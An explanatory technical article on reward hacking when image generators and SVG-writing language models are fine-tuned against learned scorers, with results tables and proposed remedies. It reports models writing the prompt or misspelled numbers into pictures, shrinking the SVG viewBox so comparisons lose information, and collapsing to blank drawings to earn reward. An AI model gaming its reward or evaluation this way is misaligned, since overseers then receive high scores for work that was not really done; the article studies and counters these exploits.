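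Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps works poorly because the gradients explode, so DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps. When HPSv2 (the second version of the HPS preference scorer) supplied the reward, the average score rose from 0.270 before training to 0.303 with K = 50 and 0.347 with K = 1. DRaFT-LV also uses only the last step, but it makes two copies of the finished image, adds fresh noise to each, denoises them and includes their gradients too. It scored 0.354, while ReFL, an earlier method by Xu and colleagues, scored 0.343 in the same test.

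*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an even worse result with full backpropagation. Within two passes through the training data, the generator was making the same image for every prompt. The paper's method, AlignProp, picks K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. It earned a higher reward than K = 1 did, contrary to what the DRaFT results would suggest.

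Prabhudesai and colleagues switched the added weights off for part of the denoising and found that early steps mostly determine what a picture shows and late steps its fine detail. A gradient that passes only through the last step can still change more than detail, because the weights it trains act at every step. Clark and colleagues had to leave the trained weights on for at least 10 to 20 steps before the pictures changed much.

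### What happened when training went on too long

Clark and colleagues first used the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, with 45 animal names as prompts. The pictures improved for a while, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring images. The predictor scores images without the prompt, so the reward does not discourage this. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the predictor during training did not prevent the collapse. A bonus for differences between pictures, measured with LPIPS, restored some variety, but the aesthetic score fell and the pictures could look overly stylised.

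Training on HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photographic. A larger run on a weighted sum of HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor sometimes produced elaborate pictures for prompts that asked for a simple drawing. Training on plain CLIP similarity raised the score, but image quality got worse after many steps. Clark and colleagues also rewarded pictures that JPEG compresses badly. Too much of this training filled the pictures with strong fine texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms.

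One experiment deliberately trained a generator to fool ResNet-50, a standard photo classifier. The prompt asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, but the reward was the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a cat. The generator learned to give the animals cat-like textures while leaving their shapes mostly unchanged. This is a legible shortcut because people can see the change, whereas a pixel attack on such a classifier usually leaves no visible trace. The shortcut was legible even though the training had full access to the classifier's gradient, which fits the earlier point that a generator has trouble producing the faint noise that pixel attacks rely on.

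Training along a scorer's gradient can produce noisy images, though. In *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a generator that needs only two to four steps. When it followed ImageReward's gradient directly, its images contained high-frequency noise. The noise disappeared when they trained a second scorer to imitate ImageReward's preferences and used that scorer's gradient instead. The second scorer reads the generator's compressed code rather than the pixels, and it kept learning throughout the run. Either difference could explain the improvement. Both versions of the generator followed a gradient, so the result is stronger evidence against ImageReward's pixel gradient than against gradients in general. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) takes a similar approach but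 still adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, on the view that no practical technique fully prevents over-optimisation.

Clark and colleagues trained an image generator to score well on HPSv2, a preference scorer, and used another, PickScore, as a check. Shrinking the added weights after training limited exploitation of the scorer better than stopping early or using a KL penalty. However, both scorers are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model, so the check could miss an exploit that works on both.

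### Reward sharpness

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack and try to measure it. Their hypothesis is that a scorer agrees with people where its score changes slowly from one picture to the next, and misleads where a tiny change to the picture moves the score a lot. They define the sharpness of a reward $r$ as the average score lost when each picture $x$ undergoes the worst change of length less than $\rho$:

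$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \right]$$

Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so they take a single step of length $\rho$ straight down the gradient:

$$S \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, r(x) - r\!\left(x - \rho\, \frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\right]$$

For small $\rho$ the bracket is close to $\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$, so sharpness is roughly the length of the pixel gradient multiplied by a constant.

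Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT-K, using HPSv2 as the reward, and tracked sharpness throughout the run. They used PickScore and ImageReward as proxies for human preference. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.802 and with ImageReward at −0.669, which they take as confirmation of the hypothesis.

The correlation between sharpness and PickScore is weak confirmation, because the measurements come from successive stages of one training run. If sharpness rose by a constant amount at each checkpoint and PickScore fell by a constant amount, their correlation would be exactly −1 even if neither affected the other. Anything else that grows steadily during training, such as the distance from the starting model, would correlate with PickScore just as strongly. A better test would compare many runs after the same number of steps, or check whether PickScore drops most in the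 intervals where sharpness rises most, but Kim and Sim report neither.

### Training on a deliberately worsened score

Their remedy, RSA-FT, is an experiment on the same idea and therefore better evidence than the correlation. It leaves the scorer's weights alone, which avoids the expense of adversarial training. The generator makes a picture, and the method calculates the small pixel change that lowers the score most. It does the same for the generator's weights. Then it makes the picture again with the worsened weights, adds the harmful pixel change, and scores the result. The gradient of this lower score updates the original weights:

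$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r\big(x_0(\theta + \epsilon_\theta) + \delta\big) \right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the change to the weights and $\delta$ is the change to the pixels. If we ignore the change to the weights, the generator maximises roughly $r(x) - \rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$. Suppose one picture scores 0.300 with a gradient of length 2, and another scores 0.290 with a gradient of length 0.5. At $\rho = 0.01$ their worsened scores are 0.280 and 0.285, so the second picture now scores higher.

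Kim and Sim tried RSA-FT with four gradient methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The fourth, DRTune, backpropagates through only a tenth of the denoising steps, spread evenly over the process. HPS was the reward in every run, and the prompts came from a test set called DrawBench. (HPS scores here are on a scale about 100 times that of the DRaFT results.)

| Training | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
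| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 | 21.34 | 0.477 |
| DRTune with RSA-FT | 31.16 | 21.52 | 0.540 |

RSA-FT improves every score. The pixel and weight changes mostly help on their own too. According to the paper's supplement, DRaFT-LV's HPS score on another set of prompts was 26.87 without RSA-FT, 27.30 with the pixel change alone, 27.83 with the weight change alone and 28.28 with both. Either change alone slightly lowered DRTune's PickScore, however.

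On larger generators, Kim and Sim tested RSA-FT only with ReFL and DRTune, which had gained 0.59 and 0.53 HPS points in the table above. The gains were larger on SDXL, at 0.86 to 1.54, but mostly smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, at 0.21 to 0.55, and on Flux, at 0.16 to 0.26. The Stable Diffusion 3 results match the hypothesis most closely, because ordinary ReFL and DRTune pushed PickScore slightly below the untrained model's level on both prompt sets, and RSA-FT raised it slightly above.

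### How much the results support the explanation

The evidence for reward hacking in the ordinary runs is weak. DRaFT-LV's PickScore fell by 0.06, and by PickScore's formula, that gap means people would choose the untrained model's picture about 51.5% of the time. Its ImageReward score rose. ReFL reached a much higher HPS score than DRaFT-LV without any remedy, and its PickScore and ImageReward scores also rose.

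HPS rose more with RSA-FT than without it in every comparison, which suggests that RSA-FT does more than close off exploits. If that were all it did, HPS would probably have risen less than before while the other scores rose more. AlignProp is the clearest example. Its ordinary run barely improved HPS, and its run with RSA-FT still finished behind ordinary ReFL on all three scores. This looks more like RSA-FT improving a poorly optimised run than stopping a run from exploiting the scorer.

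The size of the pixel change is also puzzling. Kim and Sim found $\rho = 0.01$ to work best. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and a change of total length 0.01 moves each by about 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks in the previous section, at 4/255 per value, have a length of about 14. Taken literally, the formula smooths the score over a neighbourhood that seems too small to remove exploits of ordinary size. The code may scale the step differently.

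PickScore and ImageReward are poor checks on HPS because they were trained on the same kind of human comparisons and may share its weaknesses.

The human study is more independent. Seventeen people compared pictures made with and without RSA-FT, for ReFL and DRTune on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the RSA-FT version's appearance 57% to 65% of the time and its match to the prompt 57% to 68%. Kim and Sim call this supporting evidence, since the study was too small to settle the matter. The study also left out DRaFT-LV and AlignProp, and it did not compare trained models with untrained ones, a comparison that the definition of reward hacking requires.

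In the supplement, Kim and Sim also measured how far training had moved the generator. They used Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of pictures are in a classifier's features. RSA-FT cut the distance from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune. RSA-FT probably does make gradient training work better, but it remains unclear whether it does so by removing adversarial features.

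### Whether score-only training is safer

Score-only reinforcement learning, such as DDPO or Flow-GRPO, never calculates the scorer's gradient. That sounds like protection against adversarial features, but it is only partial protection. Imagine a generator that outputs $x = \mu + \sigma z$, where $\mu$ is a picture it controls and $z$ is random noise. The gradient of its average reward has two equivalent forms:

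$$\nabla_\mu\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_x r(x)] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}[\,r(x)\, z\,]$$

The middle form, which uses the scorer's gradient, equals the last form, which uses only its scores. A score-only method therefore follows the scorer's gradient on average without calculating it. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) makes the same point about real diffusion models.

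The noise blurs the reward, so a very narrow peak in the score has less influence. A gradient method gets the same blur if its sampler adds noise, but DRaFT's sampler adds none after the first step. The methods also differ in variance, because a score-only method has to identify which of thousands of small differences between pictures raised the score. The effect of a faint pixel pattern is easy to miss among them, but the gradient reveals it immediately.

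Tighkhorshid and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They trained generators to imitate a slower teacher, with the similarity between the two models' pictures as the reward, and gave both approaches the same starting point and budget. They measured FID against real photographs, where lower is better:

| Task and reward | Score-only | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.84 | 21.72 |
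| ImageNet, four encoders | 18.60 | 19.76 |
| COCO, CLIP | 27.42 | 31.82 |
| COCO, four encoders | 26.36 | 29.56 |

The COCO gaps are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the ImageNet gaps are not. On COCO, gradient training on CLIP alone did no better than the untrained generator, which scored 31.45. The gradient version also used noise-free sampling and backpropagated through only some of the steps, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of using the gradient. Score-only training also led to reward hacking. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues ran it past the planned budget, the reward could keep rising after quality had levelled off, and the pictures developed artefacts.

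DDPO appears safer partly because it learns more slowly. Clark and colleagues raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO did, so after equal training a DDPO model has had far less opportunity to over-optimise. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also consider reinforcement learning less prone to over-optimisation, though it needs more samples. But when they compared DDPO and AlignProp at the same aesthetic score, about 7, both had converged on a saturated style with similar backgrounds and sunlight. When they made DDPO update 100 times per round instead of twice, it learned faster and over-optimised more.

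Prabhudesai and colleagues trained image generators on HPSv2 with AlignProp, a gradient method, and with DDPO. Human raters preferred AlignProp's images for quality 82.4% of the time and for match to the prompt 63.6% of the time. DDPO had hardly improved its reward by then, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method hacks more at equal reward. Raters also preferred AlignProp's image quality to the untrained model's 79.2% of the time, so following the gradient doesn't ruin a generator if training stops in time.

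Flow-GRPO used score-only training, and its quality fell sharply without a KL penalty. He and colleagues describe reward fine-tuning in general as highly susceptible to hacking. Score-only training probably makes faint adversarial noise less likely, but it does little to stop the generator from exploiting a shortcut that already appears in some of its samples.

The reward may matter more than the training method. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that preference scorers tend to push generators towards recurring styles and colours. Rule-based rewards such as GenEval's typically did more damage, which included simplified or missing backgrounds and could appear very early in training.

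## Writing the prompt into the picture, and other shortcuts

Several shortcuts that trained models have found involve putting text in the picture, because CLIP can respond to a written word much as it responds to the thing the word names.

### Why written words fool CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues found single units in CLIP that responded to the same idea in very different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

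They also showed that writing in an image could mislead CLIP, and they called this a typographic attack. CLIP identified a photographed apple as a Granny Smith with 85.6% confidence. After they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP's confidence in "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1% and its confidence in "iPod" rose to 99.7%.

CLIP's training probably accounts for this. Captions on the internet often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as a brand name or a book title, so reading those words helps CLIP pick the right caption. The training never required CLIP to distinguish a picture of an iPod from a picture of the word "iPod". A CLIP reward compares the picture with the prompt, so writing the prompt's words in the picture raises the reward more than writing any other words.

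### Six turtles, according to the lettering

VLM judges can make the same mistake. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO on prompts of the form "n animals", using LLaVA as the judge. The reward was the BERTScore recall of LLaVA's description against the prompt:

$$R = \frac{1}{|p|} \sum_{i \in p} \max_{j \in d} \cos(p_i, d_j)$$

Here $p_i$ and $d_j$ are vectors that a language model computes for the words of the prompt and the description. For each word of the prompt, the formula finds the closest match in the description, then averages the similarities. Extra words in the description do not lower the score.

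The generator learned to write something like the requested number instead of drawing it. One picture shows eight turtles under the lettering "sixx ttutttas".

Writing the number into the image was easier than drawing the right number of animals. In a two-word prompt such as "six turtles", the number supplies half of the average. To get that half by drawing, the generator has to arrange the whole canvas and add or remove entire animals, but it can get the same half with a patch of marks that LLaVA reads as "six", even a misspelled one. Black and colleagues also rescaled rewards separately for each prompt, which magnifies small differences much as GRPO does.

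They give examples of the exploit but don't report how often it occurred, and they did not fix the reward. They chose by hand the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate, and used those versions for the pictures they present as results.

Another experiment may contain a milder shortcut. With prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", nearly all the pictures drifted towards an unrequested cartoon style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human activities mostly appear as cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation would make the style a way to get higher scores from the judge.

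LLaVA was an early VLM, so current judges may not fail in the same way. A stronger judge may notice that the lettering contradicts the picture, but it can also read worse lettering, which could make it easier to fool.

### Exploits in drawing code

An SVG file describes a picture as text. A line such as `<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="20" fill="red"/>` draws a red circle, and a program called a renderer turns the shapes into pixels. Language models can write this code, but they choose it one discrete piece at a time, so a gradient cannot pass from the pixels back to the model. Reinforcement learning that uses only a score avoids this problem because it doesn't need that gradient.

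In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on two tasks. In the copying task, the model sees a picture and writes SVG code to reproduce it. The reward combines pixel differences, DreamSim similarity and code length. In the description task, the model gets a caption, and CLIP or a VLM judge compares the rendered drawing with the caption. The researchers left out the KL penalty because the reward rose further without it.

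In the description task, the model learned to print the exact prompt on the drawing with SVG's text element, which raised the CLIP score. This is easy for a language model because the prompt is already in its input, and one line of code displays it with correct spelling.

Rodriguez and colleagues responded by deleting text elements before rendering, so the words never reach the scorer. They also added an evaluator based on Qwen2.5-72B to make the reward depend less on CLIP. CLIP was a weak judge of these drawings anyway, since their simple shapes look little like the photographs it was trained on. Elsewhere in the paper, they identify the training judge as a smaller VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chosen to save memory.

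The trained model did improve by other measures. On photo captions, a larger Qwen judge's rating of its drawings rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5, and their CLIP score rose from 22.5 to 24.4. But the larger judge is from the same family as the reward model, so its rating is not very independent.

Another exploit used the viewBox, the SVG setting for which rectangle of the drawing the renderer shows. The training program originally took the size of the rendered picture from the model's viewBox, then shrank the target picture to match. The model learned to write `viewBox="0 0 1 1"`, which made both pictures extremely small. A chessboard and a plain grey square look the same when shrunk to one pixel, so the comparison lost most of its information and the reward became artificially high.

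A program outside the scorers caused the fault by letting the policy choose the size at which its own output was rendered for the test. Rodriguez and colleagues now take the rendering size from the target picture, which rules out every way of manipulating it. Deleting text elements is a less general fix, because a model could still spell out the prompt with lines and curves.

Odd use of the viewBox is not always an exploit. In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that their model drew shapes extending well beyond the frame, such as an elephant that was only partly visible. They suspect that this is easier than fitting every coordinate inside the frame. The visible picture is fine, but the hidden parts of the shapes remain in the file for anyone who edits it.

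### When shorter code earns more

Rodriguez and colleagues rewarded short code because bloated SVG files are hard to edit. With $L$ as the length of the model's code and $L^*$ as the length of the original file's code, the reward was

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\max(0,\; L - L^*/2)}{L^*}\right)^2$$

clipped to lie between −1 and 1. In some runs the code got shorter and shorter until the output became unusable.

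Under the formula, code as long as the original earns 0.75 and code half as long earns 1, so there is an incentive to halve the code for a correct drawing. Below half, the formula keeps the reward at 1, although the paper's explanation describes it as still rising. Even a flat reward would not stop a model that was already shrinking its code.

Giving a fixed reward of −1 to any code below half the original length was less stable than starting the length reward at a weight of 0.1 and raising it gradually. By the time the weight had risen, the model no longer tended to write overly short code.

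Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, had the opposite problem, a model that padded its code with redundant elements during reinforcement learning. Their length reward is full up to 1.5 times the original length and then falls smoothly to zero at 3 times. For an original of 1,000 tokens (the small units in which language models write text), the two formulas give:

| Length of the model's code | Rodriguez and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
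|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 1 |
| 2,250 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | −1 | 0 |

Under the *RefineSVG* formula, a drawing of the right length gains nothing by shrinking. The larger *RefineSVG* model went from about 8,900 tokens per drawing before the later training stages to 634 after them. The length stabilized, and the drawings came closer to their targets on every measure. The formula doesn't penalize code that is too short, so the visual similarity rewards have to prevent that.

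### How much the choice of reward mattered

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared rewards on the copying task, using their smallest Qwen model. The "outline" rewards run an edge detector over both pictures and compare the results. Lower scores are better for mean squared error (MSE) and LPIPS, while higher scores are better for DINO and for SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

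| Reward used in training | MSE | LPIPS | DINO | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.48 | 17.44 | 92.6 | 78.40 |
| Pixels | 4.77 | 10.90 | 95.85 | 88.25 |
| Pixel outlines | 4.60 | 10.95 | 95.60 | 88.30 |
| Pixels and pixel outlines | 4.50 | 10.95 | 95.65 | 88.25 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 11.30 | 95.90 | 87.90 |
| DreamSim on outlines | 4.85 | 11.35 | 96.00 | 87.90 |
| DreamSim on outlines, pixel outlines, length | 4.75 | 10.80 | 96.00 | 88.30 |
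| All of them, as a weighted sum | 4.55 | 10.75 | 96.00 | 88.45 |

The full mix is best or tied for best on three of the four measures, but the margins are tiny, and any of these rewards gave nearly the whole benefit. That makes sense for copying, because every reward compares the drawing with the same target, so a faithful copy scores well on all of them.

The table gives little information about reward hacking. Each row reports the best scores reached during a run, so a later collapse would not appear in it. No row covers the description task, where the model wrote its prompts into the pictures.

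### Blank pages that score well

A model rewarded for copying a mostly blank image can score well by drawing very little. In *Back2Struct*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn images of diagrams and flowcharts into editable SVG code. Their early reward combined a bonus for code that renders without errors, a score for suitable length, and a score for similarity to the target. Most of a diagram is white background, so a blank page already resembles it, and the model collapsed onto short, nearly empty drawings.

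Suppose that rendering and similarity each have a weight of 0.5, and that a blank page has a similarity of 0.6 to the target. The blank page always renders, so its reward is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A serious attempt might reach a similarity of 0.8 but render only half the time, because long code has more places to go wrong. Its reward is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 when it renders and 0 when it fails, so it averages 0.45, well below the blank page's 0.8.

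Yan and colleagues made two changes. They measure similarity $s$ with DINOv2, a version of DINO, and now count only the improvement over a blank page of the same size:

$$R = \frac{s - s_{\text{blank}}}{1 - s_{\text{blank}}}$$

Negative values become zero. With a blank score of 0.6, an output score of 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. They also multiply the result by 1 if the code renders and by 0 if it doesn't, so rendering alone earns no reward. In the example, the blank page now gets 0 and the serious attempt averages 0.25.

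*RefineSVG* instead counts any DINOv2 similarity below 0.3 as zero. This fixed cut-off rejects drawings that look nothing like the target, but a blank page that scored 0.6 would pass.

The pixel reward of Rodriguez and colleagues avoids the problem by rescaling both pictures to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then subtracting their average squared difference from 1. A blank page has no variance, so it becomes all zeros, provided the code guards against dividing by zero. Its average squared difference from the target is then the target's variance, which is 1, so the reward is 0.

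Yan and colleagues compared the summed reward with the new one. Their similarity averages count failed drawings as zero, so dividing by the share that rendered gives the similarity of the successful drawings alone. By that calculation:

| Training | Easy: rendered | Easy: similarity | Hard: rendered | Hard: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.0% | 0.87 | 27.0% | 0.85 |
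| Summed reward | 74.4% | 0.70 | 40.5% | 0.66 |
| New reward | 84.0% | 0.76 | 55.0% | 0.80 |

Training on the summed reward made the model's code render more often, but the resulting images looked much less like the target. Part of the fall in similarity could come from diagrams that the model previously failed to render, which are probably harder. But on the easy set, those extra diagrams would need an average similarity of only about 0.17 to account for the whole fall. That is implausibly low if even a blank page scores well, so the diagrams the model could already render probably got worse too.

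The model trained with the new reward did better on both counts, but its successful drawings still resemble their targets less than those of the model before reinforcement learning. Here the harder diagrams could explain the difference. No run tested the blank-page correction alone, so its effect can't be separated from that of the multiplication.

### Rules against known tricks

A person can recognise each of these exploits by looking at the picture or the code, and a short script can then remove it before the output reaches the scorer. This is a form of input sanitising, and it does little against adversarial noise, which has no label in the file.

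Chen and colleagues used such rules to block tricks they expected. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, wrote SVG code from captions, and the reward came from CLIP or from SigLIP, a similar model. Any output that contained one of SVG's three text elements earned zero, as did code that failed to render. This is harsher than deleting the text and scoring what remains, because including any text forfeits the whole reward. The researchers also removed drawings centred on text from the training data, and dropped prompts with words such as "logo", "label" or "sign" from one of their test sets.

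A ban like this also blocks legitimate uses of text. Another of their test sets includes stop signs, which the model has to draw without a text element. The ban would be useless for Yan and colleagues' diagrams, which depend on written labels.

The same defence is harder to apply to an ordinary image generator because its output is only pixels. A program would have to find the lettering and paint over it before scoring. A text detector might miss lettering as garbled as "sixx ttutttas", which could still raise the judge's score. Some prompts also ask for words in the picture, and those words should not be painted over.

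Rules also depend on someone noticing a behaviour and deciding that it is a trick. Chen and colleagues found that a CLIP reward led their model to use plain, named colours such as red and blue, while SigLIP led it to use muted ones. The model also added more and more unrequested details, such as sprinkles on a cake or a surfer on a beach. The researchers see these details as making the scenes more complete, but extra objects that suit the caption may also raise its similarity to the picture, so the reward could favour them whether or not people want them.

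The model got worse at counting late in training, with no visible trick. A VLM judge not used in training rated how well the drawings matched the requested numbers of objects. That rating peaked at 60.0 out of 100 after 360 training steps and fell to 51.4 by step 780, while the rating for matching colours to objects rose from 81.0 to 84.7. This looks more like a blind spot than a shortcut, and the code contains nothing a rule could delete.

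## A preference scorer, an object detector and their sum, tested on Janus-Pro

The training runs described so far mostly differ in model, prompts and reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the scorer. Hong and colleagues kept the model and prompts the same and changed only the reward. They trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, with roughly 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Janus-Pro generates an image one patch at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence one word at a time.

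### Four rewards and eight scores

One of the four runs used the preference scorer HPS as its reward, and another used the object detector Grounding DINO. A third used ORM ("output reward model"), a VLM fine-tuned to answer whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Training was set to last about 3,000 steps, or three passes through the prompts.

The prompts came from Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, who had trained Janus-Pro on a mix of such scorers. Their detector reward is usually the share of the prompt's objects that the detector finds. When the prompt also says where things should be, the reward becomes

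$$R = 0.6\,s + 0.4\,f$$

where $f$ is the share of objects found. The position score $s$ is 1 if the objects lie far enough apart in the right direction and 0 if the direction is wrong. If they are too close together, $s$ is the overlap of their boxes. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", any picture in which the detector finds a bird well above some scissors earns the full 1, even if the bird has three wings. ORM's reward is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

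Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores during training. Training with the HPS reward raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and ORM scores. When the detector or ORM was the reward, that scorer's score rose while the HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores fell. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

The other three scores did not rise consistently under any reward: PickScore, VQAScore (a VLM's probability that the picture shows what the prompt describes) and UnifiedReward (a VLM fine-tuned to rate pictures overall). PickScore is closely related to HPS and so is a weak check on it, but it still did not rise consistently with HPS, so even a closely related scorer can give some warning.

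The HPS curves stop at 1,200 steps because the scores began to collapse shortly afterwards, so the charts leave out the worst part of that run. Each chart covers only one type of prompt, such as texture or position, so some of the mismatch between scores may come from the choice of prompts.

### Bright colours, plain scenes and broken objects

The HPS-trained model made pictures with vivid backgrounds and dramatic colours, which often became oversaturated and unrealistic. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues report something similar in diffusion models, where training on human-preference rewards often led to uniform styles and overexposed pictures. The models trained on the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle. These scenes matched the prompts better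 but were less varied and less realistic.

Some flaws appeared under all four rewards. Hong and colleagues sort them into distorted objects, duplicated or broken parts, and separate things blended into one. A request for a cup above a tennis racket produced physically impossible rackets, and a request for a person to the right of a bear produced a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues present these flaws as a deeper form of reward hacking, in which the policy gets higher scores by bypassing correct structure. Their evidence better supports the view that the reward models fail to detect the flaws. The measure they built for visible flaws did not rise meaningfully during any of the runs, which means training failed to remove the flaws. This does not show that the flaws earned reward or that training made them more common.

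### The paired test

To test whether the scorers detect such flaws, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but human annotators judged one clean and the other flawed. A scorer got 1 point for rating the clean picture higher, half a point for a tie and no points for rating the flawed one higher.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
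|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would give about 101 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 7. HPS and DeQA are therefore indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse than guessing, by 2.4 and 3.0 standard deviations, so using them as rewards would slightly favour flawed pictures.

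Grounding DINO failed differently, by giving both pictures the same score 71% of the time. When the scores differed, the clean picture scored higher in 46 of 59 cases. ORM and UnifiedReward had a similar pattern, and ties like these indicate that a model isn't detecting the difference between the pictures.

This test resembles the earlier suggestion to remove a suspicious feature and score the picture again, but it is less precise because the two pictures in a pair can also differ in colour, layout and style. HPS may sometimes have scored the flawed picture higher because it was better in another way, such as lighting. Editing out the extra limb and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged would better isolate the limb's effect on the score.

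### Why adding the detector helps only in part

Hong and colleagues found that the combined reward still produced saturated colours, and they describe its training as biased towards HPS gains. The bias may seem odd because, in the four example pairs they show, HPS scores range only from 0.23 to 0.34, while detector scores range from 0.4 to 1.0.

Ties in the detector's scores probably explain much of it. Suppose the detector gives four pictures for the same prompt a score of 1.0, and HPS gives them 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. The totals then differ only because of HPS. GRPO, which Jiang and colleagues used to train Janus-Pro, magnifies these small differences into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The detector affects the advantages only when the policy misses or misplaces an object in some of the pictures, which should happen less often as the policy improves.

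The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how the sum would do on the paired test. The detector would decide 59 pairs, 46 of them correctly. HPS would decide the other 143 and get about 76 right if it were as accurate on them as it was overall. The sum would then be right on about 61% of pairs, which is better than either scorer alone, but it would still choose many flawed pictures. In all four example pairs, the detector gave both pictures the same score and HPS rated the flawed one higher, so the sum would have chosen the flawed picture every time. Training methods that look for disagreement among scorers would also struggle with a flaw that most of the scorers miss.

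A small human study by Jiang and colleagues gives more direct support for combining scorers. Eight graduate students ranked pictures from four versions of Janus-Pro solely on how they looked, with 3 points for first place and 0 for last. The version trained with HPS and Grounding DINO as scorers averaged 1.94. Adding a third scorer, a model that answers questions about each object in the picture, raised the average to 2.06.

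Training on the question-answering model alone gave the best result of any reward on a benchmark of complex prompts, but the students nearly always ranked its pictures last, averaging 0.22. This is strong evidence of reward hacking, since the ranking came from people. But the fourth version, which also used a single scorer, averaged 1.78, not far below the combinations. (The paper is inconsistent about whether that scorer was the detector or ORM.) Adding scorers did not always help either, since the model did worse on all six of the benchmark's measures when Jiang and colleagues added ORM to the other three.

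### What GPT-4o made of the trained models

Hong and colleagues also tested their trained models on *WISE*, a benchmark from Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025). Its 1,000 prompts, such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument", require some knowledge. GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, rates each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, which have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the overall score. All figures below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

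| Size | Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | No training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B | Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 |
| 1B | ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 |
| 1B | HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.379 |
| 7B | No training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
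| 7B | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B | Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| 7B | ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.485 |
| 7B | HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |

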